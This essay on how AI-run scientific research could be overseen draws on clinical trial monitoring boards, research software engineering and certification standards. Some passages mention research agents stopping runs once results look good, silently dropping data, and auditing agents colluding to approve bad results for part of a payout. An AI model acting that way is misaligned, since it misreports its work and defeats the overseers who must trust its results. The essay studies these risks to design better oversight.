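Clinical trials raise a problem that the other two posts don't have to solve. Someone needs to check the results while the trial is running, because they may show that one treatment is killing people. But investigators who see the results may treat patients differently or stop the trial when it suits them. In 1967 a committee led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute to have outside experts review the accumulating data in large trials.

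Such a group is now usually called a data and safety monitoring board. It typically includes doctors who know the disease, a statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or patient advocate. Since 1998 the US National Institutes of Health has required a board for multi-site trials it funds if the treatment may put participants at risk. The members see results that the investigators don't, and they normally advise the sponsor, which decides whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

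A smaller trial may have an independent safety officer instead, usually a doctor or researcher with experience of the disease, the treatment and clinical trials. This person reviews harm to participants, departures from the protocol, recruitment and missing data, and may recommend ending the trial. The officer must have no financial or scientific conflict of interest with the trial or its principal investigator. However, the officer and the investigator write the charter together, including the criteria for stopping the trial. In small studies with minimal risk, the investigator may do the monitoring alone.

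No general licence or examination exists for either role. Members qualify by experience and by having no stake in the outcome. An ethics committee approves the monitoring plan before the trial starts.

Part of the board's work is statistical. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the investigators test for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they look once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as they see a significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Boards therefore agree on stricter limits in advance. Under one common method, called O'Brien-Fleming, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.000005 at the first of five looks, 0.008 at the third, and 0.041 at the last. These limits keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

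An AI research agent that checks its results after every run and stops when they look good makes the same mistake much faster. An overseer could require the agent to follow a stopping rule written before the first run.

In April 1989 the board monitoring the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended ending treatment with two drugs, encainide and flecainide. Many doctors prescribed drugs of this kind to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a sign of higher risk after a heart attack. According to the preliminary report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 56 of the 730 patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a monitor who checked only for that effect would have let the trial continue.

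Trials stopped early because a treatment seems to work can also exaggerate its benefit. In a 2010 review in *JAMA*, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that had not been stopped early. On average, the shortened trials showed considerably larger effects. Their relative risks, the rates of bad outcomes with treatment divided by the rates without it, were 0.71 times those in the other trials. The difference was largest in small trials. Overseers therefore have reason to treat stopping a run that looks successful differently from stopping one that looks dangerous.

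### A profession without a law

By the early 2010s, much of science depended on software, but universities had few suitable jobs for the people who wrote it. Many worked as postdoctoral researchers on short contracts. Universities judged them by their publications, even when their main contribution was code that other researchers used in their own papers.

At a March 2012 workshop in Oxford run by the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, a group discussed this problem and began using the title "research software engineer". Rob Baxter and colleagues made the case for the role in a paper later that year. Supporters formed a UK association in 2013 and held their first conference in 2016. The association became a formal professional body, the Society of Research Software Engineering, in 2019, and similar groups appeared in other countries.

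An engineer may write new software with a research team, make an existing program faster, add automated tests or teach researchers to write better code. Many engineers have a doctorate, but the title requires no degree, examination or licence. It also gives them no power to stop a project. If a scientist ignores advice to test a program, the engineer can usually only complain or leave.

The clearest gains were in careers. Universities began advertising jobs with the title "research software engineer", and some set up central groups that lent staff to several projects. University College London had one of the first of these groups. A UK research council funded seven fellowships in its first round for research software engineers, which gave some engineers the standing to lead their own programmes.

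Universities wrote job descriptions for the title that fitted their existing grades, so it didn't create a national pay scale. Some of the larger groups had junior, senior and leadership posts, so a good engineer there could be promoted without becoming a lecturer. These gains were uneven, and many people in the field still had fixed-term contracts.

There is much less evidence that the profession made research more reliable. It's reasonable to expect trained engineers to reduce errors in code, but the spread of a job title doesn't show that they do. The history does show that people can create a recognised role within about a decade if they agree on a name, organise themselves and persuade a few employers and funders. The institution, a funder or the law would still have to give an overseer the power to withhold approval.

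### What carries over to AI-run research

An institution could combine features from all four precedents.

| Feature | Precedent | Use in AI-run research |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people direct and inspect | Good Laboratory Practice | The principal investigator directs the project, and the overseer compares the paper with the raw data and logs |
| A signed agreement that guarantees time and authority | Radiation safety officer | A letter of appointment that states the hours available for each run and the grounds for pausing it |
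| Stopping rules written in advance | Clinical trial monitors | Software that pauses the agent under agreed conditions until the overseer has looked |
| A central team that serves many projects | Research software engineers | AI specialists who read logs for several departments |

The one change the central team needs is funding from the institution's general budget. Software groups often recover their costs from the projects they help, which makes sense when the scientist is a client. But an overseer who depends on that scientist for next year's salary has a reason to approve the work.

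Speed is a bigger obstacle. A monitoring board may meet every few months, and an animal study can last two years. The Toronto agent, by contrast, worked for hours without a message from the researcher. Periodic inspection would usually come too late to redirect a run that short, so the overseer would have to rely on automatic pauses and then examine what triggered them.

Knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI than in radiation safety. The current radiation rules generally treat training as recent for seven years, but the NRC now argues that even experience from a few years ago may not prepare someone for today's treatments. AI companies release new models every few months.

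Most AI-run research also has no outside regulator. The FDA can reject a study, and the NRC can act against a hospital's licence. A university could ignore its own overseer without any comparable penalty unless funders or journals refused work that lacked a proper check.

The most important difference is what the overseer measures. US rules limit the public's radiation exposure from licensed activities to 100 millirem a year, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. An officer can measure a dose, compare it with the limit and show the reading to anyone who objects.

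That limit is a legal choice about how much risk to accept, not the point where radiation becomes safe. In 2026 the NRC considered setting such a threshold but decided that the scientific evidence did not support one, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The NRC still uses a model in which risk rises steadily with dose. The limit works because dose has a unit and instruments can measure it.

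Research quality has no standard unit of measurement, as radiation does. Counting errors doesn't give a score that people could agree on, because a wrong number may invalidate a paper's conclusion or make no difference to it. Expert judgement varies too. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Judgements this inconsistent can't be used like radiation readings to decide when to stop work.

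An institution could instead ask overseers to make research as sound as reasonably possible. A long-standing principle in radiation safety similarly requires facilities to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the limit. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing this principle with more specific requirements, arguing that it could add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told the Associated Press that the principle had created a "moving target", while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. If people can disagree this much about what is "reasonable" when doses can be measured, an overseer with no other standard would find it very hard to defend a decision to stop someone's research.

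Some faults in AI-run research do have clear tests, however. An overseer can check whether the raw file behind a figure exists, whether the paper accounts for every run, and whether someone approved a change to the agent's limits. If a check fails and the overseer pauses the project, they can show others the evidence. Whether the question was worth asking, or the benchmark hard enough, remains a matter of judgement.

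## How could overseers be trained, tested and certified?

An overseer who pauses a project because a raw file is missing can prove that it is missing, but pausing one because the benchmark looks too easy requires colleagues to trust the overseer's judgement. They may reasonably want evidence that this judgement is good, which in many jobs is a certificate. Nobody appears to offer one for overseeing AI-run research, and the nearest existing certificates mostly test knowledge of rules and procedures. A more useful exam would give candidates real outputs, some of them faulty, and count the faults they find.

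### How a credential is built

The usual model is ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published the third edition in March. Under the standard, a certification body examines candidates, and an accreditation body can check that the certification body does so competently and impartially. *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, gives the example of people who weld pressure equipment, who need approval under EU law and can get it from a certification body accredited to the standard.

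Designing a certification scheme starts with a job analysis. The February 2025 draft of the standard's third edition (ISO, 2025) requires this analysis to identify the tasks needed to do the job well, the competence each task needs, any prerequisites, suitable ways of testing, and how often people must renew the certificate. One task for an overseer would be to find out what an agent left out. In the corrosion example, that means tracing 60 plates from the raw file through the code to the report, and noticing that the report includes only 55. An examiner could test this by giving candidates an hour with the files, but hardly with a multiple-choice question.

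Analysts normally study people who already do the job, but there are few overseers. Analysts could instead watch people who do similar work under other titles, such as the scientist who directed agents at the New York synchrotron. The five abilities described earlier are a reasonable first list, but they come from past failures. A job analysis might show that overseers spend most of the day on something else, such as tracking down missing records.

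The next step is a competence standard. The draft defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and qualification as the education, training and experience that someone can demonstrate. A doctorate in chemistry is a qualification, whereas finding the five missing plates shows competence. The draft also requires that experts help design the scheme and that no interest group dominate. Preventing such dominance would matter for overseers because AI companies know the systems best but would gain from an easy examination that made their products look well supervised, and principal investigators would gain from overseers who rarely stop anything.

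The examination can be written, oral, practical or based on observation, as long as different versions are equally hard. Whoever decides whether to grant the certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate. A certification body may also sell courses, but under the draft this counts as a threat to impartiality that the body must control.

A certification scheme can require training or experience beforehand, though the draft doesn't specify how much. Some supervised practice seems worth requiring for overseers; the rule for radiation safety officers requires a year of supervised work. Practice would give candidates feedback that reviewers seldom get in ordinary work, since those who miss an error usually never hear about it. The first candidates would have no experienced overseer to learn from, so a field specialist and an AI specialist might have to supervise them together.

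Certificates also expire. The draft bases the renewal period partly on how fast the technology changes and how much harm an incompetent person could do. Both suggest a short period for overseers. INAB describes certificates that last three years. A laboratory that changed its AI model every four months would use about nine models in that time. A certification body could add a short test after an important change, and the draft would require it to publish how existing holders could show that they met the new requirements.

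Accreditation does not guarantee that an examination tests every skill an overseer needs. The draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the scheme intended it to measure. If the scheme left out the skill of reading logs, an accredited body could run a fair and consistent examination that never tested that skill.

### What existing certificates test

Three voluntary certificates cover subjects close to an overseer's work. The US organisation PRIM&R offers the Certified IRB Professional (CIP) for people who help run institutional review boards, the US name for research ethics committees (PRIM&R, *Certified IRB Professional (CIP®) Exam*). The privacy association IAPP certifies Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals, or AIGPs (IAPP, *AIGP Study Guide*, 2026). ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers Advanced in AI Audit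 (AAIA).

| | CIP | AIGP | AAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 130 multiple-choice questions in three hours | 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours |
| Main subjects | US rules on research with human participants, and the work of review boards | AI laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing techniques |
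| Experience or credential needed | Two years' full-time experience within the past seven | None listed in the study guide | An existing audit or accounting credential |
| Renewal | Every three years, through education credits or another examination | 20 education credits a year | Continuing education |

(The CIP's experience rule comes from PRIM&R's *CIP Eligibility*, and its renewal terms from O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, a page on the US government's careers site.)

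None of the published outlines includes checking whether a scientific result is correct. More than half of the CIP examination concerns the duties of review boards, such as consent, privacy and the criteria for approving a study, according to PRIM&R's *CIP® Exam Body of Knowledge/Content Outline* (2025). The closest topic is the review of reportable events, which include research misconduct. The questions describe situations that someone with two years' experience would have met, and PRIM&R's *CIP® Companion* explains that each question refers to a regulatory source. This works when a regulation settles the answer, but A-Lab's makers could not have used a regulation to decide whether an X-ray pattern should have a peak at 21.1 degrees.

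The AIGP exam includes case studies, so it tests more than definitions. But a candidate could answer one of IAPP's sample questions correctly without ever having opened an agent's log. The question asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning.

ISACA's AAIA certificate comes closest. Its outline covers supervising AI outputs and decisions, testing AI systems, choosing samples and collecting evidence, all of which an overseer would do. But the supporting tasks concern an organisation's policies, controls and business objectives. Passing also depends only on the total score, so a candidate could do badly on auditing techniques, which make up about a fifth of the examination, and still pass. ISACA's 2025 guide lists four of its other certificates, but not the AAIA, as accredited under the previous edition of ISO/IEC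 17024.

ABSA International, a biosafety association, registers people based on their education and experience, and certifies those who also pass an exam on subjects such as risk assessment and decontamination. This knowledge would help someone overseeing a robot that handles pathogens to keep them contained, but would be of little help in interpreting the experiment's results.

Critics often complain that certificates measure memory. The scenarios and case studies partly address this, because candidates have to apply what they know. Multiple-choice questions have a bigger weakness for this job: candidates know there is something to find and can see the answer among the options, whereas an overseer reading a plausible report has neither advantage.

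Repeated attempts further weaken the evidence a pass provides. ISACA allows four attempts in twelve months, and PRIM&R allows any number, 90 days apart. If someone below the required standard has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time, they have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁴).

Entry rules can shut out capable people. ISACA opens the AAIA only to systems auditors it has certified and holders of certain other audit and accounting credentials, so a statistician who had spent years finding errors in clinical trials could not take the exam without first earning one of these credentials. For the CIP, PRIM&R counts part-time work in proportion, so someone who spends half their time on review boards needs four years to qualify. These rules may suit the existing jobs, but an overseer's certificate that required two years as an overseer would exclude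 nearly everyone. It would be fairer to let anyone try a practical test.

### What training achieves

Many researchers already use AI without feeling trained for it. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 worldwide survey of researchers in which 58% used AI tools, up from 37% the year before, but only 27% believed they had adequate training. Some of that 27% may be overconfident, and their answers concern ordinary use, which is easier than overseeing an agent that works for hours without help.

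There is more evidence on courses in research ethics. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences and found an average improvement of about half a standard deviation. Roughly, a typical person who had taken such a course would score higher than 69% of people who had not. The gain is worthwhile, but it is mainly in ethical knowledge and judgement. Someone who had become much better at recognising conflicts of interest could still overlook a leaked test set.

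Johannes Katsarov and colleagues analysed 30 studies in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (2022) and found that courses generally worked best when learners became emotionally involved in working out how to handle a problem, and less well when they mainly debated ethical questions intellectually. This favours giving trainee overseers a real agent's project, with a deadline and an impatient principal investigator, and then showing them what they missed.

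But practice may help less than one would hope. In the trials of peer reviewers described earlier, training barely improved their ability to find planted errors. Finding errors is closer to an overseer's job than taking an ethics course is, so this result should count for more here. Those reviewers worked from manuscripts, and nobody seems to have tested whether people trained to use logs and audit agents improve more. Until someone does, an institution should test its trainees before and after a course instead of assuming that attendance made them competent.

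### Learning each skill without AI first

Training might fail because the trainee never learned to do the work being checked. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) propose that early-career researchers carry out the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can do and criticise them independently. These parts include choosing methods, running them, diagnosing errors and interpreting results.

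They assume that AI does the core tasks of science better than people, and argue that science would still need people who understand its results. In this sense, a research community understands a finding only if it can explain and challenge it, and can keep the necessary skills without depending entirely on a particular AI system. Since people retire, each generation has to learn these skills again.

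Heidari and Mohseni set no fixed number of repetitions. More senior researchers would judge when someone is competent enough to use AI more freely. A supervisor might allow this earlier for tasks such as polishing prose. Heidari and Mohseni's proposal concerns having AI do the work, and they accept that people can learn with an AI tutor.

In one experiment, people who used AI help while learning a new programming library later understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging, and the help did not save them significant time. This is one study of one programming task, so it doesn't establish how long a chemist should work without a robot. But it is directly relevant to oversight, because much of an overseer's work with an agent's code is debugging.

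Heidari and Mohseni think it is pointless to police students' private use of AI, because nobody can verify it. They want doctoral programmes to test what students can do, and suggest oral defences of methods, analyses that students perform live in qualifying examinations, and critiques of unfamiliar work. All three would adapt well to overseers:

- In an oral defence, an examiner could ask why a method suits the data and what result would count against the hypothesis.
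- In a live analysis, the candidate could clean the raw corrosion data and justify each exclusion.
- For a critique, the candidate could receive an agent's paper, code and logs from a project they had never seen.

The critique is closest to an overseer's job. The other two show whether candidates can do the science, but not whether they know how agents fail. An overseer's examination should therefore have one part without AI and another in which candidates can use audit agents, including one that sometimes raises false alarms.

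The proposal has drawbacks. A student who does everything by hand will probably publish less than one who doesn't, and the two may compete for the same job. Heidari and Mohseni recognise this and ask universities to give mentoring more weight in promotion and funders to pay for the time it takes. Their reliance on senior researchers' judgement is also risky, since a professor might confuse competence with doing things the traditional way. A scientist with a disability who needs AI to write code could fail a test of unaided programming but still be excellent at finding errors. ISO's draft requires reasonable adjustments where they don't undermine what the assessment measures, and this assessment isn't meant to measure the ability to type code.

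### A seeded-error test

A seeded-error test would directly measure how well a candidate finds errors. The examiner collects outputs from research agents, plants known errors in some of them, and counts how many the candidate finds.

Suppose an exam contains 50 faulty outputs and 50 sound ones, and a candidate flags 40 of the faulty outputs and 10 of the sound ones. Their sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs they flagged, is 80%. Their false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs they flagged, is 20%.

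Psychologists often combine the two figures in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which estimates how well a person distinguishes faulty from sound:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, this candidate's d′ is about 1.7. Someone who cannot tell the difference at all has a d′ of zero.

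| Candidate | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate above | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.7 |
| Someone slower to object | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 1.7 |
| Someone who flags nearly everything | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 |

The last candidate has the highest sensitivity and no ability to discriminate. The first two discriminate about equally well but would suit different jobs. A laboratory working with explosives would probably prefer the first, who misses fewer faults, while a group running cheap simulations might prefer fewer interruptions. A pass mark should therefore set limits for misses and false alarms separately, as well as for d′. (The measure also assumes that a reviewer's suspicions about faulty and sound outputs both follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true.)

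With 50 faulty outputs, the candidate's measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If the pass mark were 75%, the examiner could not be confident that the candidate's true sensitivity was above it. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 faulty outputs. Reviewing even the original 100 outputs would take 300 hours at three hours each, so a realistic scheme might spread them over a year of supervised practice, at about six hours a week.

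The average can also hide a serious weakness. If ten of the faulty outputs contained omissions, such as missing corrosion plates, a candidate who caught every fault except those ten would still score 80%. The examiner should report results by type of fault, although with only ten examples of each the estimates would be rough.

Someone also has to check that the outputs used as sound examples are sound. Otherwise the best candidates might lose marks for finding errors that the examiner missed. This check could be difficult in a field where experts disagree, as they did about A-Lab's products. Examiners should also ask candidates why they flagged each output, since a candidate might reject a faulty paper over a problem it doesn't have.

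Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so examiners should use faults from real agents' records where they can. They would need to keep replacing these faults, because candidates may pass on the answers and new models may fail in new ways. Slower replacement suits a subject such as law better. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* gives the usual replacement rate for its AIGP examination as 10–15% of each version a year.

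A high test score would not guarantee the same performance at work, where far fewer than half of the outputs may be faulty. If 5% of 1,000 outputs were faulty, the first candidate would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190, so only about 17% of their flags would be right. Overseers might also search less carefully when faults are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An institution could detect this by occasionally planting errors in ordinary work, as long as it removes them before anyone publishes the results.

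### Approving a person, a system or an institution

A personal licence would be the easiest qualification for an overseer to take from one employer to another, and it would let a small institute hire someone without running its own tests. But a general licence wouldn't show that its holder understood the institute's field or the AI agent it was using. ISO's draft lets a certificate state limits and conditions, so a certificate could, for example, cover machine-learning experiments but exclude wet laboratories.

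A licence would also go out of date. Education credits help, but they may show little more than attendance. A PRIM&R webinar on reviewing AI research counts for 1.5 credits towards renewing the CIP, according to PRIM&R's *IRB Review of AI Research*. Watching it might well help a review board member, but an overseer would need to show that they could find a new model's faults.

Overseers could be certified for one named AI system, much as airline pilots hold a general licence and a separate rating for each type of large aircraft they fly. The test would use the agent they will supervise, with the same tools and logs. It would be hard to decide what counts as a new system, however. Aircraft types change slowly and regulators must approve important modifications, while an AI company can update a model overnight. Repeating a 300-hour test after each update would be impractical. A short test on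 about 20 recent outputs could reveal a major problem with the overseer's performance, but it would be too small to detect a modest decline.

Institutional approval can cover working conditions that an examination of the overseer can't. An inspector could find out whether overseers have enough time, can see complete logs, and can pause a run without asking the principal investigator. Even a brilliant overseer would fail with only ten minutes per project, and testing that person wouldn't reveal why. Accreditation bodies already assess testing laboratories in a broadly similar way under ISO/IEC 17025. However, an institution with excellent procedures might still have an overseer who can't find errors.

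For now, it is probably most practical for institutions to appoint overseers themselves, after testing them on the field and system they will supervise. An outside body could check the test and the working conditions. ISO (2026) acknowledges that other forms of qualification are sometimes more appropriate than certification, and that seems true here while the job is so new.

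## Should oversight become a separate profession?

An institution that tests and appoints its own overseers has created a post, but a profession requires more. Members of a profession share a body of knowledge, can take it from one employer to another, and usually have some say over who else may do the work. Research software engineers gained a title and jobs without having a say over who else may do theirs. Overseers could do the same, so whether the post is worth paying for is a separate question from whether oversight should become a profession.

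### What a separate post would add

The most obvious benefit of a separate profession is more time to check results. A PI with dozens of agents can't spend three hours on each result, but a full-time overseer can check about ten a week. The overseer can also be independent, because their salary and reputation don't depend on the paper being published.

Professional overseers would build up skill faster than principal investigators (PIs). Suppose a research agent silently drops data in 5% of its projects. A PI who runs ten projects a year has a 40% chance of encountering the fault that year (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and may not notice it. Someone who checks 100 projects a year will encounter it about five times. If they recognise it once, they can learn what it looks like in a log and warn the next research group.

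Finally, an overseer would give people someone to go to with concerns about an agent's work. At present, a student who suspects that an agent invented a number can either raise it with the PI, who may not want to hear it, or allege misconduct, which is a drastic step over a single number.

These are reasons to expect better checking, but nobody seems to have compared similar projects with and without an overseer.

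### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an overseer could make things worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the reputation of an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, although they had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot couldn't work without them, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to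 correct the mistake, the warning started again.

The French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The autopilot had also met the terms of its safety certificate, which only required it to give the pilots a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots had failed. AI companies' terms often place the blame on users in a similar way, by telling them to check the output.

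Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

In research, a university could appoint one overseer for 200 projects, which would leave about nine minutes a week for each, and require that person's signature on every paper. If a paper turned out to be wrong, the university could cite the signature as evidence that the work had been overseen.

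Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses and the blame fell mainly on the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Errors in research also tend to come out slowly, so an institution usually has time to read the logs before it blames anyone.

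The best reply to Elish's objection is that AI-run research already has moral crumple zones, which in the corrosion example are the PI and the student who typed in the question. Leaving out the overseer doesn't protect either of them. An institution can protect the overseer by holding them answerable only for the checks they recorded, and by taking responsibility for how much time it gave them. If it won't accept those terms, it would do better not to create the post, because a signature from someone who couldn't check the work misleads everyone who relies on it.

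### Would principal investigators stop checking?

Once someone else is paid to find errors, a PI may stop looking for them. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, gives some support to this worry. Volunteers monitored a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid had not reported and to follow its wrong advice.

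If the PI stops checking for faults and leaves it to the overseer, the harm depends on how good the overseer is. Suppose the PI finds 40% of faults and the overseer finds 60%. If both check independently, together they find 76% (1 − 0.6 × 0.4). If the PI stops checking, the overseer still finds 60%, which is more than the 40% the PI found alone. But if the overseer finds only 30%, the institution is paying for an overseer and finding fewer faults than it did with the PI alone.

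These totals also don't show how the mix of missed errors changes. If the PI, who usually knows the field best, stops checking, implausible results may be published more often even if the total number of errors falls.

An institution can reduce this risk by keeping the PI's and the overseer's checks separate. Each would write down the result they expect and the checks they made before seeing the other's verdict. Occasionally planting an error for the PI to find would show whether they are still checking the work.

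### The administrative load

Scientists already complain about paperwork, with reason. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US research institutions and federal funders that works to reduce red tape, has surveyed principal investigators three times about how they spend their research time. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of the 23,325 investigators invited to the first survey replied. More than 13,000 answered the second, in 2012.

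*Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that PIs in the first two surveys spent an average of 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements. By 2018 the share had risen to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week. It was higher for research on people or animals and for PIs with several grants or large budgets. These are the PIs' own estimates, and only about a quarter of those invited answered each of the first two surveys, so the true average could differ somewhat. The requirements also include writing proposals and reports, which nobody could abolish entirely.

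If twelve hours a week spent on requirements is 44.3% of research time, the total is about 27 hours a week. If dealing with an overseer added two hours, requirements would take up just over half of that total (14 ÷ 27 ≈ 52%).

But checking results is part of doing research, and somebody has to do it. A PI who did one three-hour check a week would use 11% of those 27 hours. An overseer who took over that check would save the PI time as long as the resulting forms and meetings took the PI less than three hours a week. Institutions should measure whether they do, because the saving could easily disappear.

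The partnership's remedies are mostly shared templates and online repositories, so that people don't write the same document many times. The equivalent here would be software that fills in the overseer's record from the agent's logs. Masucci also says the burden is growing partly because compliance is easier to measure than the success of research. An overseer whose employer counts completed forms will have good reason to ask for more of them.

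### Are there enough experts?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that more AI-generated research requires more human experts to review it. They also ask where those experts will come from, since automation may take away the practice that builds judgement or put people off research degrees. The supply of experts could then shrink as demand for them grows. Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, and they do not measure either supply or demand.

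However, the need for overseers could grow faster than people can train for the role. Suppose a university's agents produce 40 results a week and each result needs a three-hour check. Four overseers, each spending 30 hours a week on checks, could handle that. If the output doubled every year, the university would need 32 overseers after three years, and most people take longer than that to finish a doctorate.

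This is a serious problem, but it would arise with or without a separate post. If the checks need 32 full-time people, the PIs can't do them in their spare hours. The university would have to run fewer projects, check only a sample, or label some results as unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues suggest resolving minor cases automatically, which would help if the software could reliably identify them.

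Creating the post might increase the supply of overseers a little. Many people with doctorates leave research because they can't find a permanent job, and some would presumably stay for this one. A compulsory licence would probably reduce the supply, at least until enough people held it.

### Four alternatives to a new post

**Training every scientist.** In *AI Agents are 'Aeroplanes for the Mind'* (2026), Dashun Wang would leave responsibility with the researcher. Wang studies how science works, and his team at Northwestern University built SciSciGPT, a set of agents that does tasks such as statistical analysis for that field. Building on Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind, he compares agents to aeroplanes, which are faster but harder to control and do far more damage when they crash. Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026) describes his solution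 as a "pilot-in-command" model, in which a crew of agents assists the researcher. Wang doesn't want complete automation to be the central goal, and would design platforms that preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise.

Training scientists this way is hard to object to, and it keeps the person who knows the field involved, but it would not give a PI more time or any independence from the result. "Pilot in command" is also a legal term for the pilot whom US aviation rules make directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish cites the rule as an example of responsibility staying with a person while much of the control moved to software. Two of the three Air France pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly. Airlines also rely on mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators, so the comparison supports having specialists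 as well as pilots.

In their article on automated laboratories, da Silva and colleagues recommend measures that don't need a new post, such as preregistering AI pipelines and giving reviewers checklists. Preregistering a study means recording the plan before seeing any results. For an agent, the plan could specify the model version, the instructions, the data, the rules for excluding data, and how the agent will choose between runs.

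Medicine has some evidence that this works. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is about what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose an outcome afterwards.

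Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, though. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their plans, and reported in 2019 that 58 had misreported their outcomes. The journals published these trials despite having editors, peer reviewers and reporting guidelines. In the corrosion example, a rule against dropping plates would help only if someone counted the plates.

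*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that science needs new shared infrastructure for verification, as it once needed peer review. Earlier reforms assumed that others could question and punish contributors, which doesn't hold for AI agents. The paper calls for workflows that outsiders can observe by default, verification that can grow with the volume of research, and clear attribution.

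Tomašev and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, which would lock part of the revenue from an AI-generated finding until an independent laboratory had reproduced it. If the replication failed, the system would automatically notify anyone building on the finding. Replication has an advantage over reading logs, because a laboratory that tested new plates would probably see some coatings fail even if the first agent had kept no records. But most academic findings never earn any revenue, so someone else would have to pay for their replications. The system would speed up an overseer's work, but someone would still have to decide what a failed replication means, since the second laboratory might have made the mistake.

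**AI systems that check other AI systems.** This is the only alternative that could easily keep up with the volume. Its weakness is that the checkers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and as the agent they check. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel of nine AI judges described earlier was equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.44).

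Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them, so an institution can't solve the problem just by buying its checker from a second company.

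Tomašev and colleagues worry about collusion, in which an auditing agent approves a bad result in return for part of the payout. They would assign auditors at random, hide the identity of the agent that produced the result, and penalise agents caught cheating. These measures might deter collusion, but they would not help when two honest agents independently make the same mistake. A person is useful partly because people make different mistakes from agents. The scientist at the New York synchrotron caught only a minority of the errors, but some of those were errors the agents had missed.

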